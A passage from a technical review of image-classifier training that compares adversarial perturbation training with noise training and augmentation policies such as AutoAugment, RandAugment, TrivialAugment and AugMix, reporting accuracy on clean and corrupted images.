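| Adversarial, pixels only, 4/255 | 80.4% | 47.7 | 19.2% |
| Adversarial, three layers | 81.7% | 45.0 | 23.0% |
| Adversarial, three layers, no dropout on perturbed images | 79.4% | 54.7 | 14.1% |

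Random shifts with the same structure barely improved clean accuracy, so the gain comes from the adversarial search. The whole gain disappeared without matched dropout, which is therefore at least as important as the layers. Enlarging the pixel perturbation also failed, because clean accuracy began to fall beyond a certain size. However, a change of more than 100 levels helped because it was the same across a whole square. A single l∞ budget is therefore a poor guide to a perturbation's effect on clean accuracy.

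Structured perturbations also helped models that pixel perturbations harmed. For MLP-Mixer, a network with neither convolutions nor attention, pixel perturbations lowered clean accuracy from 78.3% to 77.2%, while three-layer perturbations raised it to 79.3%. For a very small transformer trained with strong RandAugment, pixel perturbations lowered clean accuracy from 64.3% to 62.8%, while three-layer perturbations raised it to 65.6%. With weaker RandAugment, even pixel perturbations helped this transformer, so whether a perturbation harms a small network depends partly on the other augmentations used.

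The method's main drawback is its training time, which is about seven times that of ordinary training because it uses five attack steps and twice as many training images per batch. Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*, reduced this to about twice the ordinary time by learning one three-layer pattern for the entire dataset. The backward pass that computes the network's gradients also computes the gradient used to update the pattern.

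Their universal pattern fooled the network far less often than perturbations made for each image, yet it raised clean accuracy by at least as much, so a strong attack is apparently unnecessary for improving accuracy. The gain required both the layers and the clean images. Without the layers, accuracy ended slightly below ordinary training at every budget they report, and without the clean images it fell 1.8 points short. Chiang and colleagues also found that the training had not settled in a flatter region of the loss, a common explanation for better generalisation, and that the perturbations made for each image led to a sharper one.

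### Stronger recipes and larger pretraining sets

The size of these gains depends on what else the training includes. Chiang and colleagues tested a small vision transformer with two training recipes. The weak one only crops and flips the images, while the strong one adds RandAugment and MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels.

| Method | Training time | Weak augmentation | Strong augmentation |
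|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 12.7 hours | 72.9% | 79.9% |
| Pyramid, one step | 36.5 hours | 73.5% | 79.5% |
| Pyramid, three steps | 61.8 hours | 74.7% | 80.2% |
| Pyramid, five steps | 88.9 hours | 74.2% | 80.1% |
| Universal pyramid | 26.6 hours | 74.6% | 80.3% |

The best gain from the universal pattern fell from 1.97 points with weak augmentation, where a shrinking budget helped, to 0.44 with strong augmentation. Strong augmentation alone added seven points in the same 12.7 hours, so it is the better one to try first, and adversarial perturbations then add a little more. Chiang and colleagues chose the budget without a separate validation set, and the remaining gain is small enough for that to matter. When they later checked the models on an independent collection of test images, the universal pattern at 8/255 kept its advantage, at 0.43 points, but at four of the five other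 budgets the advantage was only 0.10 to 0.13.

More data also reduces the benefit, but less sharply. Herrmann and colleagues pretrained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-21K, which is roughly ten times as large as the usual ImageNet, and used perturbations only in this stage. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean images, the model reached 85.35% with their method, 84.82% with pixel perturbations and 84.42% with none. The gain of 0.9 points is about half of what the method achieved without the larger set, although the image resolution also differed. The gain persisted after fine-tuning without perturbations, so the network had learned something useful from them in pretraining. If the perturbations work mainly by preventing overfitting, they should help even less on the web-scale collections that developers now use for pretraining, which are much larger than ImageNet-21K.

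## Effects on robustness to noise, blur and other shifts

Common corruptions change an image far more than adversarial perturbations do. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C has an average l2 norm of 2.2 to 5.3, depending on its severity, and the heaviest fog reaches 10. The usual l2 budget for adversarial training on these images is 0.5. The training objective doesn't cover changes as large as fog, yet AdvProp improved ImageNet networks' accuracy on corrupted images, and Sridhar and colleagues found gains on CIFAR-10-C that peaked at a training budget of 2/255.

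Other researchers had found no benefit. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* that earlier studies used published robust models without adjusting the perturbation budget for corrupted images.

### The best budget for corrupted images

Kireev and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 at many budgets and averaged its accuracy over 15 corruptions at five levels of severity. On CIFAR-10-C, ordinary training gave about 74.5%, an l∞ budget of 1/255 gave 82.7%, and the standard defensive budget of 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly worse than no adversarial training at all. They also used ImageNet-100, which has a tenth of ImageNet's classes. The best budget for each norm gave these results:

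| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, l∞ | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial, l2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |

The best l2 budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.1, which changes each value by less than half a pixel level if spread evenly over the image. One-step attacks work at budgets this small without catastrophic overfitting, so training time rose only from 0.8 to 1.3 hours.

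Results for individual corruptions show why larger budgets do worse:

| l2 budget | Gaussian noise | Brightness | Fog | Contrast | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.1% | 93.3% | 88.5% | 76.4% | 74.6% |
| 0.01 | 59.6% | 93.2% | 86.7% | 72.3% | 78.2% |
| 0.1 | 83.4% | 92.0% | 77.5% | 63.5% | 83.4% |
| 0.2 | 85.1% | 90.2% | 71.5% | 59.3% | 82.9% |
| 0.5 | 83.8% | 85.4% | 61.5% | 50.5% | 79.4% |
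| 1 | 78.4% | 79.0% | 54.1% | 44.0% | 73.7% |

A budget of 0.1 is enough for most of the gain against noise. Larger budgets mainly reduce the network's accuracy on images in general. Brightening images barely affects an ordinary network's accuracy, so the brightness column roughly follows clean accuracy, and it drops by 13 points between budgets of 0.1 and 1. At a budget of 1, accuracy on 13 of the 15 corruptions is between 71.5% and 81.5%. Most corruptions no longer lower this network's accuracy much, but it makes many mistakes even on clean images.

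A defender may accept that loss, because an attacker searches for the worst change within the whole perturbation budget and robustness to attacks does not extend far beyond the training radius. Fog and camera noise involve no such search, so training with a small radius protects well against them and a larger radius adds no benefit.

Kireev and colleagues chose each budget by accuracy on the test corruptions, which could inflate the results. When they used four other corruptions instead, they chose the same budget in five of six cases, and in the sixth the test accuracy did not change.

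The gain on ImageNet-100-C is under one percentage point in either norm, and the paper does not explain why it is so much smaller than on CIFAR-10-C. The l2 network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network at the lowest severity (70.1% against 70.9%) and more accurate at the highest (27.9% against 25.4%). It gained almost nothing on other kinds of shift. Accuracy stayed at 33.2% on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of the same classes, and fell from 5.9% to 5.5% on unusually hard photographs.

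Adversarial training also affects a network's calibration error, the average gap between the probability it assigns to its answers and the share of them that are right. Training at 1/255 reduced this error from 16.6% to 10.8% on CIFAR-10-C but raised it from 2.9% to 3.9% on clean images. On ImageNet-100-C, the l∞ network was less well calibrated than the ordinary one, and the l2 network was slightly better calibrated.

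### How a tiny budget protects against large noise

A linear classifier shows how training with an l2 budget of 0.1 can help against noise about fifty times as long. If the classifier's weights have l2 length ‖w‖₂, the worst perturbation of length ε changes its score by ε‖w‖₂. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per pixel value changes the score by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. An adversarial perturbation of length 0.1 therefore changes the score as much as typical noise with σ = 0.1. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that noise has a length of about 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5, similar to the heaviest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C.

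*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) extends this link to deep networks. If a network misclassifies a noticeable share of noisy copies of an image, some small adversarial perturbation of that image must also cause an error. Training that pushes the nearest errors further from the image should therefore reduce errors under noise too.

The argument relies on the randomness of noise, so it barely applies to blur or fog. Consistent with this, training with an l2 budget of 0.1 raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 52.9% to 81.6% for the three noise corruptions, and from 80.1% to 83.8% for the other twelve. The three noise corruptions account for about two thirds of the total gain.

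### Training on Gaussian noise

If noise accounts for so much of the gain, a developer could add Gaussian noise to the training images, which needs no gradients. However, Kireev and colleagues found that this can make the network adapt to one amount of noise. They added noise with σ = 0.05 to every CIFAR-10 training image, then measured the network's loss on test images at noise levels from 0 to 0.1. The loss was lowest just below 0.05 and higher on both sides, even on clean images.

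This is possible because of the geometry of high-dimensional noise. A Gaussian noise vector with n values has a length close to σ√n when n is large, because the variations in individual values average out. For σ = 0.05 and a CIFAR-10 image, the length is 2.77 with a standard deviation of only about 0.035, so nearly all the noisy copies lie on a thin shell around the clean image. Training minimises the average loss on that shell and does not require the loss inside it to be low.

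Adversarial training minimises the largest loss within a ball of radius ε around the clean image. If that maximum is low, the loss is low everywhere in the ball, including at the clean image. In practice an attack only approximates the maximum, and one-step training at larger budgets can fail through catastrophic overfitting, much as noise training does. Kireev and colleagues saw no such failure at their small budgets, but their ball is too small for the bound to cover noise of length 5.

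Leaving half the images in each batch clean mostly fixes the problems with noise training. With this change, the best noise level was σ = 0.1. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, higher than with adversarial training, and clean accuracy rose from 92.5% to 93.2%. Adversarial training did not benefit from the same mixture.

The comparison favours noise training, because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions and the other two noises resemble it. Averaging the published results separately for noise and for everything else gives a fairer picture:

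| Training on CIFAR-10 | Three noises | Other twelve corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.9% | 80.1% |
| Gaussian noise on all images | 84.6% | 79.4% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 89.8% | 83.9% |
| Adversarial, l2 budget 0.1 | 81.6% | 83.8% |

On the twelve corruptions other than noise, adversarial training and the better form of noise training perform equally well. Adding noise to every training image makes the network slightly worse on these corruptions than ordinary training does. Adversarial training therefore has no advantage over well-tuned random noise on this benchmark, although it requires less care in mixing perturbed and clean images.

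On ImageNet-100-C the difference was larger. Adding noise to half the training images gave 55.2% accuracy, against 48.4% for l2 adversarial training, but lowered clean accuracy from 86.6% to 83.8%. Adding noise to every image gave 46.7%, below ordinary training. Even adding noise to only half the images did not fully remove the overfitting, since the network's loss was about 1.6 times as high at σ = 0.2 as at σ = 0.45.

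An earlier paper, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, also reported that training with Gaussian noise did better than adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C overall, while adversarial training did better on every kind of blur. Its adversarially trained model used a budget of 8/255, well above the best budget for corruptions. Its noise training drew a different noise level for each image, which should limit the overfitting.

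### Fog and low contrast

Both kinds of training reduce accuracy on some corruptions. At the best l2 budget, accuracy falls from 88.5% to 77.5% in fog and from 76.4% to 63.5% at low contrast. The decline starts at the smallest budget tested, 0.01, and continues at every larger one.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) explains this by splitting image changes into frequencies. A high-frequency change varies from one pixel to the next, as noise does, while a low-frequency change varies slowly across the picture. An ordinary network is very sensitive to changes at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise both make it much more robust at high frequencies but less robust at the lowest ones. The network then depends on broad light and dark areas, which fog and low contrast wash out. At the most severe contrast level,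 one adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 55.29%, compared with 85.66% for an ordinary one.

An average over 15 corruptions does not show this trade-off. A developer of outdoor cameras could choose the adversarially trained network for its nine-point lead on CIFAR-10-C and lose eleven points in fog. In the same experiments, AdvProp, which keeps separate statistics for clean images, lost almost no accuracy in fog (88.2%) but still fell to 68.6% at low contrast.

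### Perturbing the network's features

Since l2 budgets did better than l∞ budgets, Kireev and colleagues tried LPIPS, a perceptual distance based on a network's activations. Finding the worst image within an LPIPS budget is slow because the attack must repeatedly bring the image back within the limit, and no simple formula does that.

Their method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), avoids the problem by adding perturbations directly to the input and to the activations of several inner layers. It computes all the perturbations in one gradient step and limits the l2 length of each one separately. The method is "relaxed" because no actual image has to produce the perturbed activations. As with perturbed text embeddings, nobody can look at such a sample to check its label.

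RLAT reached 84.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 48.8% on ImageNet-100-C, compared with 83.4% and 48.4% for l2 training. Over three runs on CIFAR-10 it averaged 84.0% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the small gain there is probably real. Most of that gain came from the three types of noise and from glass blur. Accuracy on foggy and low-contrast images fell by almost another point each. Training took 1.8 hours, compared with 9.4 hours for an earlier method that approximates the LPIPS budget more closely but scored lower.

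### A penalty in place of a budget

Noise and blur damage an image but leave it recognisably from the same source, which researchers call a domain. A classifier may also be given images from a different domain, such as house numbers when it was trained on handwritten digits. In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) used adversarial samples to imitate domains for which they had no data.

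They began with a hard limit, as in adversarial training. The goal was a low loss on the worst data distribution within a distance ρ of the training distribution. That problem is intractable, so they replaced the limit with a charge for distance. For each image x with label y, the method looks for the image x′ that maximises

L(θ, x′, y) − (γ/2) · ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂²

where h(x) is the output of the network's last hidden layer and γ sets the price of distance. Measuring distance in these features allows large changes in pixel values, such as adding colour to a grey digit, as long as the network still represents the image in a similar way. The label never changes.

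The weight γ limits the size of perturbations, as the budget ε does, but a larger γ keeps samples closer to the original. Let v be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features. Moving the features by d raises the loss by about v·d and incurs a penalty of (γ/2)‖d‖₂², so the best move is d = v/γ. This estimate holds only while γ is large compared with the curvature of the loss. With the same γ, images move further where the loss is steeper. If the gradient has length 2 at one image and 0.5 at another, a γ of 10 moves their features by 0.2 and 0.05. Under a fixed ε, by contrast, an attack typically moves every image the full allowed distance.

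Training alternates between two phases:

1. Train the network on the current dataset, for 100 updates in the digit experiments.
2. Draw images from the dataset, take 15 gradient steps on each to raise the penalised loss, and add the results to the dataset with their original labels.

After K rounds, the network trains on the enlarged dataset. Unlike adversarial training, the method stores its perturbed images and keeps using them. It is less of a problem here that some images were perturbed against earlier versions of the network, because the aim is variety rather than resistance to an attack on the final network.

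Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested on four other collections. Accuracy improved on house numbers, digits with photographic backgrounds and computer-generated digits at every γ they tried. Measuring distance in features worked better than in pixels. Accuracy fell on USPS, a set of scanned digits that look much like MNIST. They attribute the drop to worst-case training moving the samples away from the region where USPS lies. The trade-off resembles the one for ε, since training for distant images lowers accuracy on close ones.

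The best γ depends on how far the new domain is from the training data, which is assumed to be unknown in advance. Volpi and colleagues therefore trained seven models, with γ from 1 down to one millionth, and used whichever was most confident about a given test image. This further improved accuracy on the distant domains, but not on USPS. At the smallest values of γ, the penalty barely limits how much an image changes, so the limit must come from the 15 gradient steps.

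They also trained networks to label every pixel of computer-generated street scenes from one location in one condition (dawn, fog, night, spring or winter), then tested them across locations and conditions. The method helped in most cases, and always when the training scenes were at night, where ordinary training had fitted the network to dark images. The value of γ made little difference in these tests. Nobody checked whether the perturbed images still matched their labels, so the claim that the penalty preserves meaning relies on the network's own features.

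### Recognising unfamiliar images

Some images have no correct label, such as a photograph of an animal that is not among the network's classes. The network should flag these images as unfamiliar, a task called out-of-distribution detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ways of training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. It tested 21 detection methods on each trained version, using eight sets of unfamiliar images.

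Their main score, AUROC, is the probability that a detector rates a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%. Several of the 56 networks differ only in the budget of their adversarial training:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | 88.9% |
| l2, 0.1 | 74.9% | 88.5% |
| l2, 1 | 70.5% | 86.0% |
| l2, 5 | 56.2% | 74.5% |
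| l∞, 0.5/255 | 73.8% | 87.3% |
| l∞, 2/255 | 69.1% | 83.4% |
| l∞, 8/255 | 54.6% | 70.6% |

No budget improved detection. Small l2 budgets did almost no harm, while large budgets of either kind did a lot. Clean accuracy falls alongside detection, so part of the damage may come from having a worse classifier. But some modern training recipes raise accuracy above the ordinary level and still make detection worse, so lower accuracy is not the whole explanation. Krumpl and colleagues note that adversarial training also narrows the gaps between the scores a network gives to different classes, which many detectors depend on.

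### The best current results on corrupted images

The strongest recent results on small corrupted images come from training without adversarial samples. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy of 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C, 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C and just over 50% on a corrupted version of TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with small images. About half of the training images come from a diffusion model. A second network repaints some of the images in the style of a random painting, which replaces textures but keeps object shapes. The training also uses TrivialAugment, which applies one random image operation at a time, and, for the CIFAR sets, random erasing and types of noise absent from the test.

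Their CIFAR-10 experiments with one network show how much each stage contributes:

| Training | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and flipping only | 94.6% | 71.6% |
| TrivialAugment | 96.8% | 87.1% |
| TrivialAugment, erasing and noise | 96.8% | 91.7% |
| Generated images, repainting and TrivialAugment | 96.7% | 91.4% |
| All of these | 96.5% | 92.4% |
| All of these, longer training | 97.0% | 93.5% |

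A network trained with TrivialAugment alone does better than any ResNet-18 that Kireev and colleagues trained adversarially with only cropping and flipping (at most 84.1%), and TrivialAugment also raises clean accuracy. Part of the gap may be due to the different networks, since RLAT reached 85.9% on a wider one. Generated images and repainting add little on CIFAR-10, where each figure is the best of three runs. On TinyImageNet they raised accuracy on corrupted images to 49.3%, from 40.3% with ordinary operations, erasing and noise. The diffusion model used in that test was trained on ImageNet, so part of this gain comes from extra data.

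According to Siedel and colleagues, the top models for corrupted images on RobustBench use only rule-based augmentation, while all the top models on its adversarial leaderboard use generated images. Research in the two fields has largely developed separately. Other recent work on corruptions also uses methods other than adversarial training. *AR2* (2025) trains a network to attend to the same parts of a clean image and its corrupted copy, and *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) reports better robustness to distortions without training on distorted images.

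High scores on these benchmarks depend partly on which corruptions they contain. When Siedel and colleagues tested their best models on a second set of corruptions, designed to differ from the standard set, accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.9% to 64.3% on CIFAR-100.

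## Compositional augmentation policies and how they differ

Compositional augmentation policies are rules that choose ordinary image operations, such as rotation or a colour change, set a magnitude for each, and usually chain several together. One such policy, TrivialAugment, needs no gradients and accounted for most of the improvement in the best results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The best-known policies use nearly the same operations but choose among them differently.

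### AutoAugment

Developers used to pick augmentations by hand for each dataset. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) automated the choice. Its policy is a list of sub-policies, each a pair of operations applied in order, and every operation has its own probability and magnitude. One sub-policy for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, shears the image sideways with probability 0.9 at magnitude 7 out of 10, then inverts its colours with probability 0.8. It therefore applies both operations to 72% of the images that receive it and leaves 2% unchanged.

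With 16 operations, 10 magnitudes and 11 probabilities, there are about 2.9 × 10³² possible sets of five sub-policies. The search works as follows:

1. A controller network proposes five sub-policies.
2. A small classifier trains with them on a reduced dataset, which for CIFAR-10 has 4,000 images.
3. The classifier's accuracy on held-out images serves as the reward for training the controller by reinforcement learning.
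4. After about 15,000 proposals, the five best sets become one policy of 25 sub-policies. In the final training, each image gets one of these at random.

The search took an estimated 5,000 GPU hours for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the error of a wide ResNet from 3.9% to 2.6%. Part of that gain came from Cutout, which blanks out a random square and was always used in the final training. Cutout gave 3.1% both alone and combined with completely random policies, so the search accounted for 0.5 percentage points of the reduction in this test.

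The policies also fit their datasets. The search almost never chose colour inversion for CIFAR-10, but often chose it for SVHN, where inverting the colours doesn't change which number the image shows.

### RandAugment and TrivialAugment

*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) replaced AutoAugment's search with two numbers, N and M. For each image, RandAugment draws N operations at random from a list of 14, one of which does nothing, and applies them all at magnitude M. A developer chooses N and M by trying a few values on the real task. On ImageNet, RandAugment matched AutoAugment's accuracy for ResNet-50 (both 77.6%) and beat it for EfficientNet-B7 (85.0% against 84.4%).

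The best magnitude rose with network size, from 9 for ResNet-50 to 17 for EfficientNet-B5, well past the nominal maximum of 10. AdvProp's best perturbation budget also rose with network size. Larger training sets favoured larger magnitudes too, which is surprising because small datasets usually need more protection against overfitting. Cubuk and colleagues suggest that strong distortions may obscure the useful signal when there are few images. Both trends are evidence against AutoAugment's method of picking magnitudes with a small network and a few thousand images.

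Müller and Hutter (2021), in *TrivialAugment*, removed the last two parameters. Their method applies a single random operation to each image, at a strength drawn anew from 31 levels. They compared published results for the same networks:

| Policy | CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Estimated extra cost of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard crops and flips | 82.2% | 77.2% | none |
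| AutoAugment | 82.9% | 77.6% | 40 to 800 training runs |
| RandAugment | 83.3% | 77.6% | 4 to 80 training runs |
| TrivialAugment | 84.3% | 78.1% | none |

TrivialAugment's lead on CIFAR-100 comes largely from its wider ranges for the operations. With RandAugment's ranges, it reached 83.5%. Still, a method with nothing to tune does at least as well as one that needed thousands of GPU hours, which suggests that variety matters more than fitting the policy to the dataset. This holds only for classification, since Müller and Hutter found that TrivialAugment needs tuning for object detection.

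### AugMix

The policies above were designed mainly for clean accuracy. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, aimed at corrupted images. Long chains of operations add variety but can distort an image until it looks unrealistic, so AugMix blends several short chains:

1. Build three chains, each with one to three random operations at random magnitudes, and apply each to the original image.
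2. Average the three results with random weights that add up to 1.
3. Blend this average with the original image in a random proportion.

Suppose a pixel value is 100 in the original and 180, 90 and 40 after the three chains. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their weighted average is 125. If the original then gets a weight of 0.4 and this average gets 0.6, the final value is 115, much closer to 100 than the 180 or 40 that two of the chains produced.

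AugMix makes two such versions of every image and adds a consistency term to the loss:

L(θ, x, y) + λ · JS(p, p₁, p₂)

Here p, p₁ and p₂ are the model's predicted probabilities for the original and the two augmented versions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence JS measures how far the three lie from their average, and is zero if they all agree. TRADES also penalises differences between predictions, but it searches for the perturbation that makes the difference largest, while AugMix uses randomly drawn versions.

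Hendrycks and colleagues left out operations that resemble the test corruptions, such as contrast and brightness changes. They measured the contribution of each part with a wide ResNet:

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 73.1% |
| AutoAugment, without overlapping operations | 76.1% |
| Random chains | 83.0% |
| Random chains and consistency term | 85.3% |
| Blended chains | 86.9% |
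| Blended chains and consistency term (AugMix) | 88.8% |

Random chains did much better than the searched policy, so here too variety was more useful than a fixed selection.

The study also tested adversarial training, which averaged 72.8% on CIFAR-10-C and 82.7% on clean images over four networks, compared with 87.5% and 94.9% for AugMix. The low clean accuracy suggests a perturbation budget chosen for defence against attacks. Kireev and colleagues reached 83.4% on CIFAR-10-C with the best budget for corruptions, about four points below AugMix, although the networks differ.

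The main weakness of adversarial training on corrupted images is that it tends to increase errors in fog and at low contrast. AugMix reduces both. On ImageNet-C, it lowered a ResNet-50's error relative to AlexNet from 75% to 67% in fog and from 79% to 58% at low contrast.

### One photograph, two methods

For a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photograph of a dog on grass, RandAugment with N = 2 and M = 5 might draw rotation and posterisation, which reduces the number of brightness levels.

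RandAugment uses the same magnitude scale as AutoAugment. Rotation goes up to 30 degrees on this scale, so a magnitude of 5 out of 10 means 15 degrees. At the midpoint of its range, posterisation reduces each value from 8 bits to 6.

1. **Rotation.** The picture turns by 15 degrees in a random direction. The middle of each edge moves by about 29 pixels. Where bright grass (190) replaces dark fur (40), the pixel value changes by 150 levels, while a pixel inside an even patch of grass hardly changes. Four empty triangles open up in the corners and cover about a tenth of the frame.
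2. **Posterisation.** Every value drops to the nearest multiple of 4, so 103 becomes 100. No value changes by more than 3 levels.

PGD at 4/255, run with AdvProp's five steps of 1/255, changes each value in the original photograph by at most 4, so a value of 103 ends up between 99 and 107. The dog keeps its outline and position. But the attack computes the 150,528 small changes together to raise the current model's loss, and it would produce different ones for another model or at a later stage of training.

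The l2 length of this perturbation is at most 6.1. If the empty corners of the rotated picture replace mid-grey with black, that change alone has an l2 length of about 60. The rotation is therefore at least ten times as large by this measure, yet it leaves the label just as valid.

The two kinds of magnitude therefore have no common scale. An l∞ budget that included the rotated dog must be at least 150/255, which is far too large to preserve labels. In RandAugment, a magnitude of 5 changed pixel values by up to 150 levels in one operation and by at most 3 in the other, so M does not measure distance in pixel values.

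### What keeps the label valid

PGD preserves the label by keeping the change small, whereas a policy relies on people's knowledge of which transformations leave the label unchanged, such as tilting a picture of a dog. Yang, Sinnott and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* that these transformations depend on the dataset. Rotations of up to 30 degrees are safe for most classification tasks, but larger ones are risky for digits. A long vertical shift can push the object out of the frame. A colour change can remove the feature that distinguishes a class, and Hendrycks and colleagues show a bird that appears to belong to another class as a result.

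Policies can tolerate some mistakes of this kind. TrivialAugment's wider ranges allow rotations of up to 135 degrees, which seems too much for house numbers, yet accuracy on SVHN was 98.1% with either the wide or the standard ranges. The method chooses rotation for one image in 14, and only about a third of those rotations exceed 90 degrees, so such angles affect roughly 2% of the training images. An attack that chose the most harmful angle would use them more often.

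Testing on held-out images also checks policies indirectly. If an operation often made labels wrong, accuracy would probably fall, and AutoAugment's search or RandAugment's tuning would select against it. Accuracy on held-out clean images is less useful for setting a defensive budget, because adversarial training usually lowers it even when every label is correct.

### The methods compared

| | AutoAugment | RandAugment | TrivialAugment | AugMix | PGD perturbation |
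|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Samples depend on the current model** | no | no | no | no | yes |
| **Free parameters** | 150 in the final policy | 2 | 0 | 4: number and length of chains, blending, loss weight | 3: budget, step size, number of steps |
| **Average or worst case** | average | average | average | average, with a penalty for inconsistent predictions | approximate worst case |
| **Source of label validity** | operations and their ranges | operations and their ranges | operations and their ranges | the same, plus blending with the original | small budget |
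| **Meaning of magnitude** | a point in each operation's range | one shared point for all operations | a random point | a random point | largest change to any pixel value |
| **Main cost** | thousands of GPU hours of search | a few trial runs | almost none | three images per example | one extra pair of passes per attack step |
| **Robustness gained** | some corruptions | variation like its own operations | many corruptions | noise, blur, weather and digital damage | attacks within the budget; at small budgets, also noise and blur |

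AutoAugment's 150 parameters are the type, probability and magnitude of each of 50 operations. TrivialAugment's count of zero parameters excludes the list of operations and their ranges, which every policy needs.

Augmentation policies transform images before they reach the network, so a policy adds little to training time once it has been chosen. Adversarial samples add more computation to every run. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that the default version of AdvProp takes seven times as much computation as ordinary training, five for computing the perturbations and one each for training on the perturbed and clean images. *Fast AdvProp* perturbs only a small portion of each batch, which reduces the computation to about that of ordinary training.

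### An adversarially chosen rotation

An attack that can only rotate the image shares features with both PGD and augmentation policies. Suppose the attacker can rotate the image by up to 15 degrees and picks the angle that gives the current model the highest loss. The choice depends on the model and aims at the worst case, as in PGD. But as in an augmentation policy, the magnitude is an angle, many pixel values change a lot, and the label remains valid because rotated objects keep their class.

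Two separate choices therefore define an augmentation method: which changes it allows, and how it selects one of them.

| Allowed changes | Random selection | Selection by highest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Small change to each pixel value | random noise | FGSM, PGD |
| Ordinary image operations | RandAugment, TrivialAugment, AugMix | adversarial rotation |

"Adversarial" describes how the changes are selected, and a norm budget is only one way to limit them. Adversarial AutoAugment and AugMax also belong in the bottom right cell because they search for harmful combinations of operations.

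*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) found that small rotations and shifts consistently reduce the accuracy of image classifiers. It compared gradient-based, random and grid searches for the worst rotation and shift. The loss has many local peaks as the angle or shift varies, so following the gradient is unreliable, unlike with small pixel changes. But a rotation has only one parameter, so an attacker can search a grid of angles instead. Testing every whole degree from −15 to 15 takes 31 forward passes and no gradients, whereas an exhaustive search over changes to 150,528 pixel values is infeasible.

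Even tiny shifts do much more damage when an adversary chooses them than when they are random. *Lost in Translation* (2024) tested whether a model matches a photograph to the same nearest image after a one-pixel shift. For DINOv2, the most accurate model in the test, the match stayed the same less than 85% of the time under random shifts and less than 63% of the time under adversarial ones. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks trained on shifted images remain highly sensitive to single-pixel shifts. Training on random examples of an operation thus does not guarantee robustness to its worst case.

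### AdvProp and AutoAugment on ImageNet

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* compares the two approaches directly on clean images. The baseline uses only standard crops, flips and colour distortions, and AdvProp uses a budget of 4/255:

| Network | Baseline | AutoAugment | AdvProp | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.8% | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.0% | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
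| EfficientNet-B4 | 82.6% | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.2% | +0.5 | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.0% | +0.5 | +0.9 | +1.2 |

AutoAugment improves networks of all sizes by about the same amount, while AdvProp improves the largest networks most. In B7, combining them gains 1.2 points, close to the 1.4-point sum of their separate gains, so most of what the network learns from perturbed images is not available from AutoAugment.

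In B0, adding AdvProp to AutoAugment lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, because 4/255 is too large a budget for such a small network.

AdvProp's advantage in large networks is less clear when it is compared with RandAugment. AutoAugment's magnitudes come from a search with a small network and are probably too mild for B7. With a magnitude chosen for B7, RandAugment raised the same 84.0% baseline to 85.0%, slightly above the 84.9% AdvProp reached alone. Cubuk and colleagues tried four magnitudes for this network, so even with tuning, RandAugment took less computation than one AdvProp run, which takes seven times as much as ordinary training. These results come from separate studies, and a difference of 0.1 points means little, but they suggest that a developer interested only in clean accuracy should tune a policy before trying adversarial samples. The AdvProp comparison did not include a tuned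 RandAugment, so it doesn't show whether AdvProp would still add as much on top of one.

The AdvProp team also asked whether AutoAugment images, like adversarial ones, differ enough from unaltered images to need their own normalisation statistics. They trained networks with three sets of statistics, for unaltered, AutoAugment and adversarial images, and used the best of four budgets for each network:

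| | B0 | B3 | B4 | B5 | B7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvProp | 77.6% | 81.9% | 83.3% | 84.3% | 85.2% |
| AdvProp with a third set of statistics | 77.9% | 82.0% | 83.5% | 84.4% | 85.2% |

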